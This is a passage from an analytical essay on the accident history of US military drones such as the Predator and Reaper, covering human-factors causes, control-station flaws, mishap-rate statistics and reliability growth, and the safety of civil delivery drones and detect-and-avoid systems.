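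Such choices change the results even for a single type of aircraft. Ferguson's 1999 thesis, *Stochastic Modeling of Naval Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps*, attributed half of the Navy's drone mishaps partly to people, compared with the 28 per cent that Williams found for the Pioneer. The Predator figures differ even more. A later Air Force study, reported by FlightGlobal, attributed 12 of 15 Predator mishaps between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical failure, which leaves at most three attributed to the crews. Williams found human factors in eight of 12. If his 12 accidents were among those 15, the two studies must have classified at least five of them differently.

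The share of accidents involving human factors also depends on the mix of aircraft. Williams chose not to combine his figures for different aircraft because their control systems differed so much. Added together, they show human factors in 97 of 310 accidents, or 31 per cent, but more than three-quarters of the 310 accidents involved the Pioneer. Manning and colleagues used a version of HFACS and found nearly the same share for the Army alone, 18 of 56 accidents, or 32 per cent. HFACS alone therefore cannot explain the 60 per cent figure.

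### Controls that reversed on the way home

External pilots had trouble with landings because left and right are reversed when an aircraft flies toward them. Pushing the stick left then sends the aircraft to the pilot's right. Landing errors by external pilots were involved in seven of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents, and take-off errors in three more. On the Pioneer, landing errors were involved in 46 of 68 human-factors accidents.

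*Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes tests of three replacements for the control box. A hand-held model of the aircraft, which the pilot tilted to make the real one follow, produced the fastest responses but did not cure the reversal. A display showing the view from behind the aircraft cured it, but pilots had to keep refocusing between screen and sky. Spoken commands such as "go north" also avoided the reversal, but the aircraft responded more slowly and less reliably.

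The Shadow avoided the problem because it had no external pilot. The Army was flying it by early 2003, so the fix was in service on one type by then. The fix also introduced a new failure mode, as the automated landing system played a part in a quarter of the Shadow's accidents. These records don't include the number of landings, so we can't tell from them whether a Shadow was more or less likely than a Hunter to crash on a given landing.

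### Two seconds on the satellite link

Latency is the time it takes for an event to be displayed to a remote operator and for the operator's command to reach the aircraft. Cummings puts it at about two seconds for a drone flown by satellite, compared with a human reaction time of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Distance accounts for about half a second of the delay. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 km up, so a picture sent from the aircraft to the pilot travels at least 72,000 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the command takes as long to return. The rest of the delay must come from the equipment, for example from compressing the video and relaying it on the ground.

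A Predator cruising at 70 knots travels 72 metres during a two-second control delay. The delay hardly matters at high altitude. Near the runway, a pilot who sees the nose drop pulls back on the stick, sees no response and pulls harder. Both corrections then reach the aircraft late, and together they overcorrect.

The Air Force's first remedy was to put pilots near the runway. By the time Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on the Predator accidents of 2003 to 2006, crews deployed to the war zones were launching and landing the aircraft, while crews in the United States flew the rest of the mission. The second was automation; Cummings wrote in March 2010 that the Air Force had "recently mandated" automatic take-offs and landings.

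It is hard to say how many accidents latency caused. In the same essay, she attributes roughly half of all Predator accidents to pilot error and presents latency as a major reason. Williams's classification had no category for latency, and only one of the eight human-factors accidents he counted on the Predator involved a landing error. Local crews may already have removed most of the problem, or the problem may have been smaller than she suggests.

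Cummings also says that the drones' accident rate was 16 times that of fighter jets, a figure no other source gives. A 2001 Defense Department report, cited by Manning and colleagues, put the rate at 10 to 100 times that of crewed aircraft. But the Air Force researchers in FlightGlobal's report found that the Predator's record matched that of the F-16 fighter at the same point in its life. These findings may be compatible, because a new drone compares far worse with fighters that have had decades of fixes than with a fighter at the same stage.

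### Controls that could stop the engine

On the Predator's control station, the function-key sequence for the aircraft's lights was almost the same as the one for cutting off the engine. Axios mentions a case from Cummings's article in which operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. In one accident that Williams studied, a pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's onboard memory in flight. The software had no safeguard against using this command at the wrong moment.

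The pilot's main display didn't show whether the autopilot was on, and the stick had no effect while it was. Switching the autopilot off meant going through four menus, which took about seven seconds on average, long enough for the aircraft to travel 250 metres at cruising speed.

Anthony Tvaryanas, an Air Force physician whose analysis Williams draws on, found that 89 per cent of Predator accident reports discussed problems with the interface, and 44 per cent of those reports named the problems as a cause. Williams thought the companies that designed control stations were partly responsible, because most were not primarily aircraft makers and did not build on established cockpit displays.

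In 1996 the Air Force's own Scientific Advisory Board called the interface between people and machine the greatest deficiency in drone design. In 2004 the service was working on a new main display for the Predator, modelled on those in fighters, but the design left some of the known faults in place. Taranto's *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* examined another 88 mishaps involving human error between 2006 and 2011, all with Predators or the larger Reapers, which crews flew from the same type of control station. The count doesn't show how many of these mishaps a better station would have prevented.

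### Handing over a flying aircraft

Drone crews transfer aircraft in flight from one control station to another, which airline pilots never have to do. If the two stations' settings differ, the aircraft switches to those of the new station.

In one Shadow accident, the automated landing system failed and damaged the aircraft. The crew sent a command to stop its engine, but the damaged antenna didn't receive it, so the software kept the command waiting. The crew's control station then took control of a second Shadow as it was coming in to land. That aircraft received the waiting command, its engine stopped, and it crashed. In a Predator accident, a crew carried out the handover checklist in the wrong order and switched off both the engine and the system that keeps the aircraft stable.

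Switching between two consoles in the same station could cause the same trouble. In July 2004 a console failed during a test of the Altair, a derivative of the Predator B (later known as the Reaper). The crew moved control to the console beside it, where a fuel switch was apparently in the wrong position, and the engine stopped. The aircraft was high enough for the pilot to work through a checklist and restart the engine.

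Less than two years later, a Predator B flying over Arizona had a similar failure. A console locked up, the pilot switched to the other one without following the checklist, and the fuel valve closed. This time the aircraft crashed, less than 100 yards from a house. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues including Cummings, describes many underlying errors that the official investigation had not addressed.

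The known mitigation in both cases was a checklist, which works only if the crew uses it. In 2006, Williams proposed a more dependable one, in which the two stations would exchange settings and check that they matched before control passed between them. He also wanted displays that would show the receiving crew every critical setting. The Altair incident had exposed the hazard without hurting anyone, but nothing in the Predator B's equipment stopped the next crew from making the same mistake.

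### Boredom and overload

Drone crews spend much of their time watching the aircraft without intervening. Manning and colleagues describe long quiet periods broken by bursts of intense work when something goes wrong. Attention declines during the quiet periods, so the crew may be least alert when an emergency begins. More automation can make this worse. On the Global Hawk, operators did not follow the mission software closely, and its status reports were hard to read because they were in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use.

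In two other cases, icing combined with crew overload led Predator pilots to lose control of their aircraft. In April 1999 a Predator over Bosnia picked up ice and lost engine power. According to the accident report, the two pilots concentrated so hard on the unfamiliar weather that they lost control, and they communicated poorly during the emergency. In March 2001 another Predator pilot lost control in icing after failing to promptly go through the checklist for a blocked airspeed and altitude system.

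A remote pilot also has fewer cues than a pilot in a cockpit, who can hear the engine change pitch and feel the aircraft shake. According to Aviation Today, NASA found that playing the aircraft's noise in the control station "proved invaluable" and may have saved some drones. This is a simple fix for part of the problem. Boredom is harder to fix, because giving one person several drones to watch fills the quiet hours but overloads that person when two get into trouble at once. Cummings's article lists both overload and boredom as lessons from the military, and neither has a remedy as definite as a landing system.

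### Ten weeks of training or two years

The Army trained a drone operator in about ten weeks, while the Air Force required two years of pilot training to fly what Cummings called "the exact same vehicles". She thought the longer course mostly preserved a culture built around pilots, since automation meant operators no longer needed stick-and-rudder skills.

Some evidence supports her. A study from the Air Force's research laboratory found that most pilots needed only 150 to 200 hours of flight time to learn the basic Predator manoeuvres and landings, and that experienced pilots did not do significantly better on simulated tasks. The review of 221 mishaps found that trained military pilots made as many errors of judgement as enlisted operators with no flying background. Still, ten weeks of training was enough for Army operators only because they controlled their aircraft by pointing and clicking.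 Air Force pilots needed to know how to fly as long as they controlled the Predator by joystick.

Short training had its own dangers. The study that FlightGlobal reported attributed 12 of the 15 serious Predator crashes from 2004 to 2006 to human factors such as pilot skill and poor teamwork. At most three crashes in the previous seven years had such causes, so the yearly number rose at least ninefold. If flying hours grew by less than that, crews were making serious errors more often per hour. One of the researchers, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Herz, told the Associated Press that the Air Force had rushed pilots to war with "the bare minimum training required".

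His team recommended that Predator crews take part in more realistic exercises with the command centre that directs air operations, which they did not routinely do at the time. According to Cummings, the military later changed its courses, once it better understood what remote pilots needed to know. But longer training wouldn't have fixed everything. Manning and colleagues sorted the Army's 18 human-error accidents by the Army's own categories. They found training failures in 22 per cent and failures in standards, such as unclear or missing procedures, in 44 per cent.

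### When the link or the plan failed

The military relied on preprogrammed responses when a drone lost its control link, as civil operators do. The Altair had such a response by July 2004, when it entered its lost-link mode while the crew was changing consoles.

The weakness of such a response is that someone has to plan it in detail beforehand. In December 1999 a Global Hawk developed a temperature fault in its electronics bay and landed at an alternate airport, as its plan specified. When the crew then told it to taxi, it accelerated towards 155 knots (nearly 290 km/h), failed to make a turn and ran off the runway, collapsing its nose gear.

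Williams traces that speed to the planning software, which inserted 155 knots, a speed meant for descents, wherever two successive points on the route differed in height by more than a set amount. The software's developers had not expected this to happen between two points on the ground. The contingency plan had worked as far as the landing, but nobody had tried the part that contained the error.

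He suggested showing the crew what the aircraft is about to do, in this case its planned taxi speed, and letting them intervene. He pointed out that people who supervise automation become slower to notice its errors and to take over, so the display alone would not be enough. Bill Sweetman, an aviation journalist, said in PBS's *How Dumb Are Drones?* that drones diagnosed their own faults poorly, so by the time one had a problem it was too late.

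### Engines, propellers and ice

Dyke Weatherington of the Office of the Secretary of Defense said that propulsion failures were the leading cause of crashes, followed by flight control failures. He told the journalist Guy Norris that in trying to make drones cheaper, "we have cut corners and that has reduced reliability". The Defense Department's 2003 study gave examples. Some drones had wooden propellers and were less carefully sealed against water than crewed aircraft, so rain did them more harm. Drones' small size also made ice more dangerous. A tenth of an inch on a Pioneer's wings had the same effect as an inch on a Boeing 747's.

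The fix was better parts and backup systems, which crewed aviation had long used. These cost money, which weakened the case for a cheap aircraft with nobody on board. The department could reasonably accept more losses of a $650,000 Pioneer than of a fighter with a pilot inside. The extra spending is easier to justify for an aircraft that flies over towns, because a crash could hurt people on the ground.

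The Predator improved. Mechanical failure caused 12 mishaps in the seven years to 2003 and at most three in the next three years, even though the Air Force was expanding its drone force. Tom Cassidy, who ran the manufacturer's aircraft business, told FlightGlobal that Air Force Predators had often flown up to 50,000 hours in combat without a mishap caused by equipment failure. A 50,000-hour period without such a mishap would rule out rates above about six per 100,000 hours at 95 per cent confidence if it had been chosen in advance, but it is much weaker evidence if the manufacturer selected it afterwards for its good record.

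Military drones continued to have mechanical problems. AVweb's *400 Military Drone Crashes Since 2001* reports on a Washington Post investigation, which found that more than 400 large US military drones had been in major accidents. The causes included mechanical breakdowns, human error and bad weather. Defense officials replied that most of the crashes had happened in war, under conditions unlikely to occur in the United States.

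### How long automatic landing waited

Automatic landing is the best test of how long a known fix can go unused, because the Army and the Air Force faced the same problem and, by Cummings's account, adopted the fix at different times. She wrote that the Army had automated every take-off and landing since it began flying drones, while the Air Force had only just decided to. Her description of the Army fits the Shadow but not the Hunter, which depended on external pilots. Their take-off and landing errors figured in 10 of the Hunter's 32 accidents.

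The Air Force had the technology in its own fleet. The Global Hawk first flew in February 1998 and had landed itself before the taxiing accident of December 1999. The order that Cummings mentions in March 2010 came about ten years after that accident and about seven years after early 2003, by which time the Shadow was in service.

Cummings blames the Air Force's attachment to pilots for its slow move away from manual flying, and she may be right, but there were other reasons to wait. The Global Hawk cost $20 million and needed weeks of planning for a flight, so its automated system was hardly ready to install on a $2.4 million Predator. The Shadow's automated system had a poor record in its early years. Crews near the runway were already landing the Predator without the satellite delay, and six of the eight human-factors accidents that Williams found on the Predator involved errors in procedure.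 For those accidents, a better control station was probably more urgent than automated flying.

An order also fixes nothing until the aircraft have the equipment. Cummings gives no date by which the Predators in service could land themselves, but the wait for an installed fix was probably longer than ten years.

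## The accident record of the Predator and the Reaper

If the military's fixes worked, the accident rate per flight hour should have fallen. The Air Force Safety Center records each aircraft type's mishaps and flight hours by year. In fiscal 1997 the Predator had 122 Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Its rate had fallen to 3.5 by fiscal 2010 and then stayed between about 3.5 and 6 until 2017. The Reaper's rate fell from 63 in 2006 to 0.6 in 2018, with a rise to 5.5 in 2015.

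The earliest rates are unreliable because they are based on so few flight hours. The *F-16 Flight Mishap History*, the same kind of table for a crewed fighter, has an extreme example. The F-16 had one mishap in 161 flight hours in 1975, a rate of 621 per 100,000 hours, and none in 2,258 hours in 1977 and 1978 combined. A cumulative rate, which divides all mishaps to date by all hours flown, is steadier.

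| Aircraft | Hours flown so far | Class A mishaps so far | Cumulative rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 64,867 | 20 | 30.8 |
| Predator | about 200,000 | 41 | about 20 |
| Predator | 2,079,054 | 134 | 6.4 |
| Reaper | 27,003 | 6 | 22.2 |
| Reaper | about 200,000 | 13 | about 6.5 |
| Reaper | 2,673,310 | 62 | 2.3 |
| F-16 | 199,787 | 31 | 15.5 |
| F-16 | 1,981,192 | 118 | 6.0 |

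The definition of a Class A mishap changed while the Predator's rate was falling. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement*, the cost threshold rose from $1 million to $2 million in fiscal 2010, the year the Predator's rate reached 3.5. An accident that cost $1.5 million to repair would have counted in 2009 but not in 2010. The change can't explain much of the fall from 122, because a destroyed aircraft counts whatever it cost, but it may explain part of the final drop to 3.5.

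### Reliability growth

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find failures and fix them. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a pattern in it that held for very different machines. When he plotted the cumulative failure rate against total operating hours, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. In symbols,

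*C*(*t*) = *K* *t*^(−α),

where *C*(*t*) is the cumulative failure rate after *t* hours, *K* is a constant for the machine, and α is the steepness of the line. If α is zero, the machine is not improving.

The line falls because engineers remove faults as they appear, and the most common faults tend to appear first. A fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours soon shows up, while one that causes a failure every million hours may not show up until the fleet has flown about that long. As the common faults are removed, engineers wait longer to find each new one, and each repair prevents fewer failures.

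Two points on the line are enough to estimate α:

α = ln(*C*₁/*C*₂) / ln(*t*₂/*t*₁).

With the first and last rows of the table for each aircraft, this gives 0.45 for the Predator and 0.49 for the Reaper. A line will pass through any two points, so these estimates don't test Duane's law, but the rows at 200,000 hours offer a rough check. The Predator's line predicts 37 mishaps by then, and the fleet had 41. The Reaper's line predicts 17, and that fleet had 13. Both differences are small enough to be chance.

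Further improvement on such a line is very slow. To cut the cumulative rate to a tenth, a fleet has to multiply its total hours by 10^(1/α), which is about 110 on the Reaper's slope. Cutting the Reaper's rate from 2.3 mishaps per 100,000 hours to 0.23 would therefore take about 290 million hours. The Reaper flew a record 292,000 hours in fiscal 2017, as Air Force Times (2018) reported, and at that pace it would take nearly 1,000 years. The multiple of 110 is uncertain because it depends on only six early mishaps. If there had by chance been four, with the same final total, the multiple would have been about 300, and with nine it would have been about 50.

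The Predator's mishap rate stopped following the Duane law. On a Duane line, the current failure rate is (1 − α) times the cumulative one, so the Predator's rate at the end of its record should have been about 3.5 per 100,000 hours. The fleet had already reached that rate in 2010, and it did not fall below it in the next seven years. The Air Force Safety Center counted 78 Predator mishaps up to October 2010, so 56 of the final 134 came later. At a rate of no more than 6 per 100,000 hours, those 56 mishaps imply at least 930,000 further flight hours, which increased the fleet's total experience by 80 per cent or more. That increase should have cut the yearly rate by about a quarter on the Predator's own Duane slope.

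Duane's line describes an organisation that keeps looking for faults and paying to remove them, since flying more hours doesn't repair anything by itself. The Air Force had less reason to do this for the Predator once it had the Reaper to replace it. That explanation is plausible, but the tables can't confirm it. They do show that the Predator's early trend was not a reliable guide to the next decade.

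### What the redesigned aircraft contributed

The Reaper is a larger aircraft that the same manufacturer developed from the Predator. The slopes of the two Duane lines are nearly the same, but the Reaper's line is much lower. By 200,000 hours, the Reaper had had 13 Class A mishaps and the Predator 41, so the Reaper's cumulative rate was about a third of the Predator's. The Predator would have needed about 11 times the hours to cut its own rate to a third through further flying and fixes.

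Part of the improvement came from the aircraft itself. A designer starting afresh can add backup systems and better parts that would be expensive or impossible to fit to an old airframe. The comparison probably understates the benefit, because a Reaper costs several times as much as a Predator, so moderate damage to a Reaper is more likely to exceed the damage-cost threshold for a Class A accident.

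But the Reaper also arrived in a service that had been flying Predators for about a decade, and its crews, mechanics and commanders had learned from the older aircraft's accidents. The Safety Center's own article credited the improvement across the drone fleet to better pilot training and changes to the airframe, while Ken Pascoe, one of the Center's engineers, credited "design and system re-engineering" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*. Neither estimated how much training and design each contributed. A new control station is an unlikely explanation, since crews flew both aircraft from the same type of station.

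Comparing the two aircraft in the same years, when the same service operated both, is fairer and gives a mixed result. In fiscal 2017 the Reaper had four Class A mishaps in 292,000 hours, a rate of 1.4 per 100,000 hours, well below the Predator's lowest. But in 2015 the Reaper's rate was 5.5, near the top of the Predator's range. The redesign probably accounts for a good part of the threefold gap, but the Reaper still had a bad year almost a decade into its record.

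### Comparison with a crewed fighter

After about 2 million flight hours, the Predator had had 134 Class A mishaps, similar to the F-16's 118. The Reaper had far fewer, with 62 after 2.7 million hours. The dollar threshold for a Class A mishap changed between the early years of the F-16 and those of the drones, so small differences in these counts mean little.

An Air Force commander named Montgomery told reporters that the Predator was getting safer faster than the F-16 had. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the Predator's accident rate at 6.6 per 100,000 hours at the time. The tables narrowly support his claim. Between 200,000 and 2 million hours, the Predator's cumulative rate fell by about 69 per cent and the F-16's by about 62 per cent. He also thought it unfair to call the Predator accident-prone, because a small fleet was flying so many hours that its crashes were bound to attract notice.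 That argument applies to crash counts but not to the rate per hour, which already accounts for the amount of flying.

The Predator compares less well with the F-16 when the two are measured in the same calendar year, at least early on. The F-16's rate had fallen to 3.2 Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours by fiscal 1990. The Predator's rate was nearly ten times that over its first 64,867 hours, and 38 times that in 1997. Cummings's statement that drones had 16 times the accident rate of fighter jets could therefore be right for some early year, but not for the Predator's whole career, because its cumulative rate was only about twice the F-16's 1990 rate. By fiscal 2011 the Air Force's drones together had a rate of 3.8, which a Safety Center analyst said was lower than the F-16's. That comparison also depends on the year, since the F-16's rate was below 3.8 in 1989 and 1990.

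All these comparisons treat the loss of a drone and the loss of a fighter as the same kind of event. In the F-16's first 2.4 million hours, the Air Force recorded 131 Class A mishaps, 123 destroyed aircraft and 46 deaths. A drone has nobody on board, so a crash that destroys an expensive aircraft may hurt no one. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) describes a typical case, in which a Reaper worth $23.6 million crashed in the Middle East command's area in August 2025, injuring no one and causing no reported damage to civilian property.

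For drones, then, the Class A rate mainly measures how often the Air Force loses or badly damages equipment. The risk to people also depends on how many are below. A rate of 2 crashes per 100,000 hours would endanger far more people over a city than over a desert, and the Air Force's tables don't record where the hours were flown.

### The record since 2018

The Air Force last updated its public table of Reaper mishaps in 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*. The magazine reported an average of 7.2 Class A mishaps a year for fiscal 2015 to 2021, but the average calculated from the Safety Center's table is 5.4. The magazine may have included ground accidents, which the Air Force leaves out when it calculates flight rates.

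For later years, the available figures cover all the Air Force's drones together. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives these numbers of Class A mishaps:

| Year | Uncrewed Class A mishaps |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 |
| 2020 | 6 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 4 |
| 2023 | 9 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025, to August | 3 |

The article describes this as an increase since 2018, which is true but depends on starting from an exceptionally good year. From 2019 to 2024 the average was 6.3 a year. Without the hours we can't calculate a rate, but if the fleet went on flying about as much as the Reaper did in 2017, the average comes to about 2.2 per 100,000 hours. That is close to the Reaper's cumulative rate and would mean that the long improvement has more or less stopped. The worst of these years, 2023, was also the one in which the Reaper had ten Class A and Class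 B mishaps, more than any other Air Force aircraft, as Air Force Times (2024) reported. (Class B is the next most serious class.)

Newer mishap totals are encouraging but don't separate drones from crewed aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports 54 Class A aviation mishaps across the US military in fiscal 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in fiscal 2025. The Air Force's 2025 total was its lowest in a decade. By late May 2026 it had 11 for the year, its lowest rate of the decade on preliminary figures.

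A known failure can persist even in a fleet that has flown millions of hours. In 2024 a Reaper crashed after its propeller came off over the Mediterranean. General Atomics, the manufacturer, suspected a ring in the gearbox that had, in the accident report's words, a "history of excessive wear and failure". The Air Force was already replacing the ring after 3,000 flight hours to reduce the risk, but this aircraft was only about halfway to that limit, so the interval was apparently too long.

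Accident rates leave out enemy fire, so a slow, unarmoured aircraft like the Reaper can have a good safety record and still be easy to shoot down. The Air Force has lately lost far more Reapers to enemy fire than to accidents. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* found 12 lost to accidents in Air Force reports going back to 2021, or about 1 per cent of the fleet a year. The fleet had 230 Reapers in September 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 28 had been lost in the war with Iran and that only 135 remained.

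### What a clean record can prove

The Reaper's rate of 0.6 in 2018 is based on about two mishaps. To judge how much can be concluded from so few, it helps to start with a fleet that has had no failures.

As with the Goodwood pilot's 18 hours, the chance of flying *n* hours without a failure at a steady rate of λ per hour is e^(−λ*n*). Statisticians usually rule out any λ that would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, so the highest rate left open satisfies

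e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives λ = ln 20 / *n*. Since ln 20 is 2.996, *n* hours without a failure support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three.

The 3 rises to about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 9.2 after four. The Reaper's four mishaps in 292,000 hours are therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3.1 per 100,000 hours, more than twice the 1.4 that the Air Force observed. For 2018, two mishaps at a rate of 0.6 imply about 330,000 hours and an upper limit of 1.9. A constant true rate of, say, 1.2 could easily have produced both years' figures, so the apparent halving is not evidence of improvement.

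The rule holds only if someone chooses the period before seeing the results, the hours resemble the flying to come, and the failure rate is steady. The last condition conflicts with reliability growth, in which engineers keep changing the aircraft. A fix should lower the failure rate but can introduce a new fault, so a cautious analyst will not fully count the old version's hours as evidence for the modified aircraft.

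### Failure rates too low to test

Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours by the rule of three takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which the Reaper fleet flies in about a year. The standard for airliners is much stricter. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to be extremely improbable, and engineers commonly take this to mean one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need 342. In the records above, the Predator and the Reaper together flew 4.75 million hours, about 0.16% of the 3 billion required.

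Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways around it. One is to fit a reliability growth curve to the failures found in testing and extend it to lower failure rates. But the curve then has to hold at rates far below any that anyone has observed, and the Predator's plateau shows how such an extrapolation can fail. The other is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli objected, as Bloomfield and Rushby do about guards, that engineers can't assume the failures are independent. Teams often make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and measuring how often their programs fail together takes as much testing as measuring one program's reliability to the same standard.

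Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They asked what a reasonable person should believe after watching a system run for *t* hours without a failure. Suppose this person began with no idea of the failure rate and treated all values of λ as equally plausible. After *t* clean hours, Bayes' rule gives each λ a weight of *t* e^(−λ*t*). The chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−λ*s*) over those weights:

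∫ *t* e^(−λ*t*) e^(−λ*s*) dλ = *t* / (*t* + *s*).

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion.

A stronger claim than this requires good reason to have trusted the system before the test began. That reason can come from a mathematical proof, a very simple design or long experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini accepted all of these as evidence, but they doubted that anyone could use them to justify a figure as low as one in a billion for complex software.

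Airliners were certified without billions of hours of testing and have proved extraordinarily safe, which is a strong reason to respect aviation's methods, which rely on analysis and backup systems as well as tests. Their record doesn't refute the argument, because the flight hours that confirm the low failure rates came from carrying passengers after certification. When the first airliner of a new type enters service, the claim about its rarest failures is still a judgement.

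Military drones never came near this limit because their failure rates were high enough to measure. The Air Force learned those rates at great expense, from 196 Class A mishaps in the Predator and Reaper fleets.

### Testing the thirty-year figure

An interviewer at Inside Unmanned Systems asked Cummings how drones fitted "your 30-year maturation timeline", so she already had the figure as a general rule. She counted from 1990 to the time of the interview, when she said "we're starting to work the kinks out". Elsewhere she has counted from the 1980s. Neither count includes a test of whether drones were mature, so the total depends on when she was asked. In 2010, counting from 1990 would have given twenty years.

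The accident tables give some possible dates of maturity that don't depend on when an interview took place. One is 2010, when the Predator's accident rate stopped falling, and another is 2018, when the Reaper's reached its lowest point. The number of years to maturity depends heavily on which date is used.

| Counting from | Years to 2010 | Years to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The 1980s | 21 to 30 | 29 to 38 |
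| 1990 | 20 | 28 |
| 1994, the first year of the Air Force's Predator count | 16 | 24 |
| 2006, when the Reaper's rate was 63 | 4 | 12 |

Thirty years is a fair description if we count from the 1980s or 1990 to the Reaper's best years. It is too long for the Predator alone, and far too long for the Reaper, which benefited from most of what the Air Force had already learned. We could also reasonably start in the 1960s, when US forces were flying jet-powered reconnaissance drones over Vietnam, and count about fifty years to 2018.

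The date at which the drones became mature is as debatable as the starting date. If maturity requires only an observed Class A rate below the F-16's 1990 rate of 3.2, the Reaper had reached it by 2017 at the latest, 27 years after Cummings's later starting date of 1990. If it instead requires that the fixes for known failures be in place and working, the propeller crash of 2024, 34 years after 1990, is evidence that at least one was not. In the same interview, Cummings says that the public began to take notice when Jeff Bezos announced Amazon's delivery drones, which she dates to 2012, 22 years after the military started. That date marks public attention, and the kind of civil drones Amazon planned had hardly begun to build up a safety record.

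Time to maturity may also be better measured in flight hours than in years, because on Duane's account reliability depends on hours flown and faults fixed. The Predator's hours were spread very unevenly over the years. It had its first 20 mishaps in 64,867 hours, fewer than the 79,000 it flew in fiscal 2007 alone. By fiscal 2011 it was flying 239,000 hours a year. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan created the demand for these flights, and in peacetime the same experience might have taken decades longer to gain.

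More flying would have exposed faults sooner, but someone would still have had to design each fix, pay for it, and take aircraft out of service to install it. The Air Force's long wait for automatic landing overlapped with the years when its drones flew more than ever.

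## Civil drones over towns and in shared airspace

The Air Force could tolerate many crashes while its drones improved, because a crash usually destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. Civil operators can tolerate fewer, because they fly over houses and share low airspace with helicopters, crop-spraying aeroplanes and other drones.

According to the FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025), Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has six motors and weighs up to 83.2 pounds (38 kg), including a parcel of up to 5 pounds. It follows a planned route, typically at 160 to 180 feet on test flights, then descends to about 13 feet and drops the parcel.

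### Falling on people

A maker can reduce the harm from falling drones by making them hit less hard or fall less often. US rules for flying small drones over people allow either approach. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm, lists four categories:

- Category 1 is for drones under 250 grams.
- Category 2 is for drones that hit no harder than a solid object with 11 foot-pounds of energy (15 joules).
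- Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) but restricts how and where the drone flies.
- Category 4 is for drones with a type certificate, the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. They can be heavier because they should fall less often.

For the two middle categories, Virginia Tech's *Means of compliance* describes a way to measure how badly a drone would injure someone it hit.

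A delivery drone is far too heavy for these energy limits. Ignoring air resistance, a falling object's impact energy in foot-pounds is its weight in pounds times the height of the fall in feet. A fully loaded MK30 that fell from 170 feet would hit the ground with about 14,000 foot-pounds, more than 500 times the Category 3 limit. Amazon therefore depends on preventing falls. It says the MK30 has duplicate flight-critical systems and a separate computer that monitors the main one and can switch control to a backup. In Amazon's tests, engineers stop a motor or disable the main flight computer to check that the drone can handle the failure.

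If a drone does fall, the chance that it hits someone is roughly

*p* = *ρ* *f* *A*,

where *ρ* is the number of people per square metre, *f* is the share of them outdoors and *A* is the area in which the drone would strike a person. Take a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre, a tenth of them outdoors, and an area of 5 square metres. Then *p* is 0.001, so about one crash in 1,000 would hit somebody. At an open-air concert with one person per square metre, the same crash would hit about five people.

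### How detect-and-avoid works

A pilot on board looks out for other aircraft and steers clear of them. When a drone flies beyond its operator's sight, sensors and software have to do this, and engineers call the arrangement detect-and-avoid. Sensors pick up another aircraft, and software follows it over several readings to estimate its position and velocity. The software then predicts how close the two will come. If **r** is the other aircraft's position relative to the drone, **v** is its relative velocity, and neither changes course, they will be closest after

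*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

seconds, when the distance between them will be |**r** + **v***t*|. If that distance is too small, the drone turns, climbs or descends. It keeps checking until the other aircraft has passed, then goes back to its route.

The drone may have little time for this. A helicopter flying at 100 knots towards a drone flying at 60 knots closes the gap at 82 metres per second. If a camera detects the helicopter 1 kilometre away, the drone has 12 seconds. If the software takes 3 seconds to confirm the detection and the drone then moves sideways at 15 metres per second, the two will pass about 140 metres apart. Detection at 500 metres would reduce that distance to less than 50 metres. Descending offers little help to a drone at 170 feet, because it is only about 50 metres above the ground.

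Some aircraft broadcast their position with a transmitter called ADS-B Out. A drone can receive the signal from many kilometres away, even in cloud or darkness, but it needs cameras or radar to detect aircraft without a transmitter. Amazon says its MK30 drone uses cameras and machine learning to recognise other aircraft. According to TrasportoEuropa, an Italian transport news site, testers flew helicopters towards the drone to see whether it would get out of the way. Neither account gives the number of encounters or how often the drone failed to react, and the safety claim depends on both.

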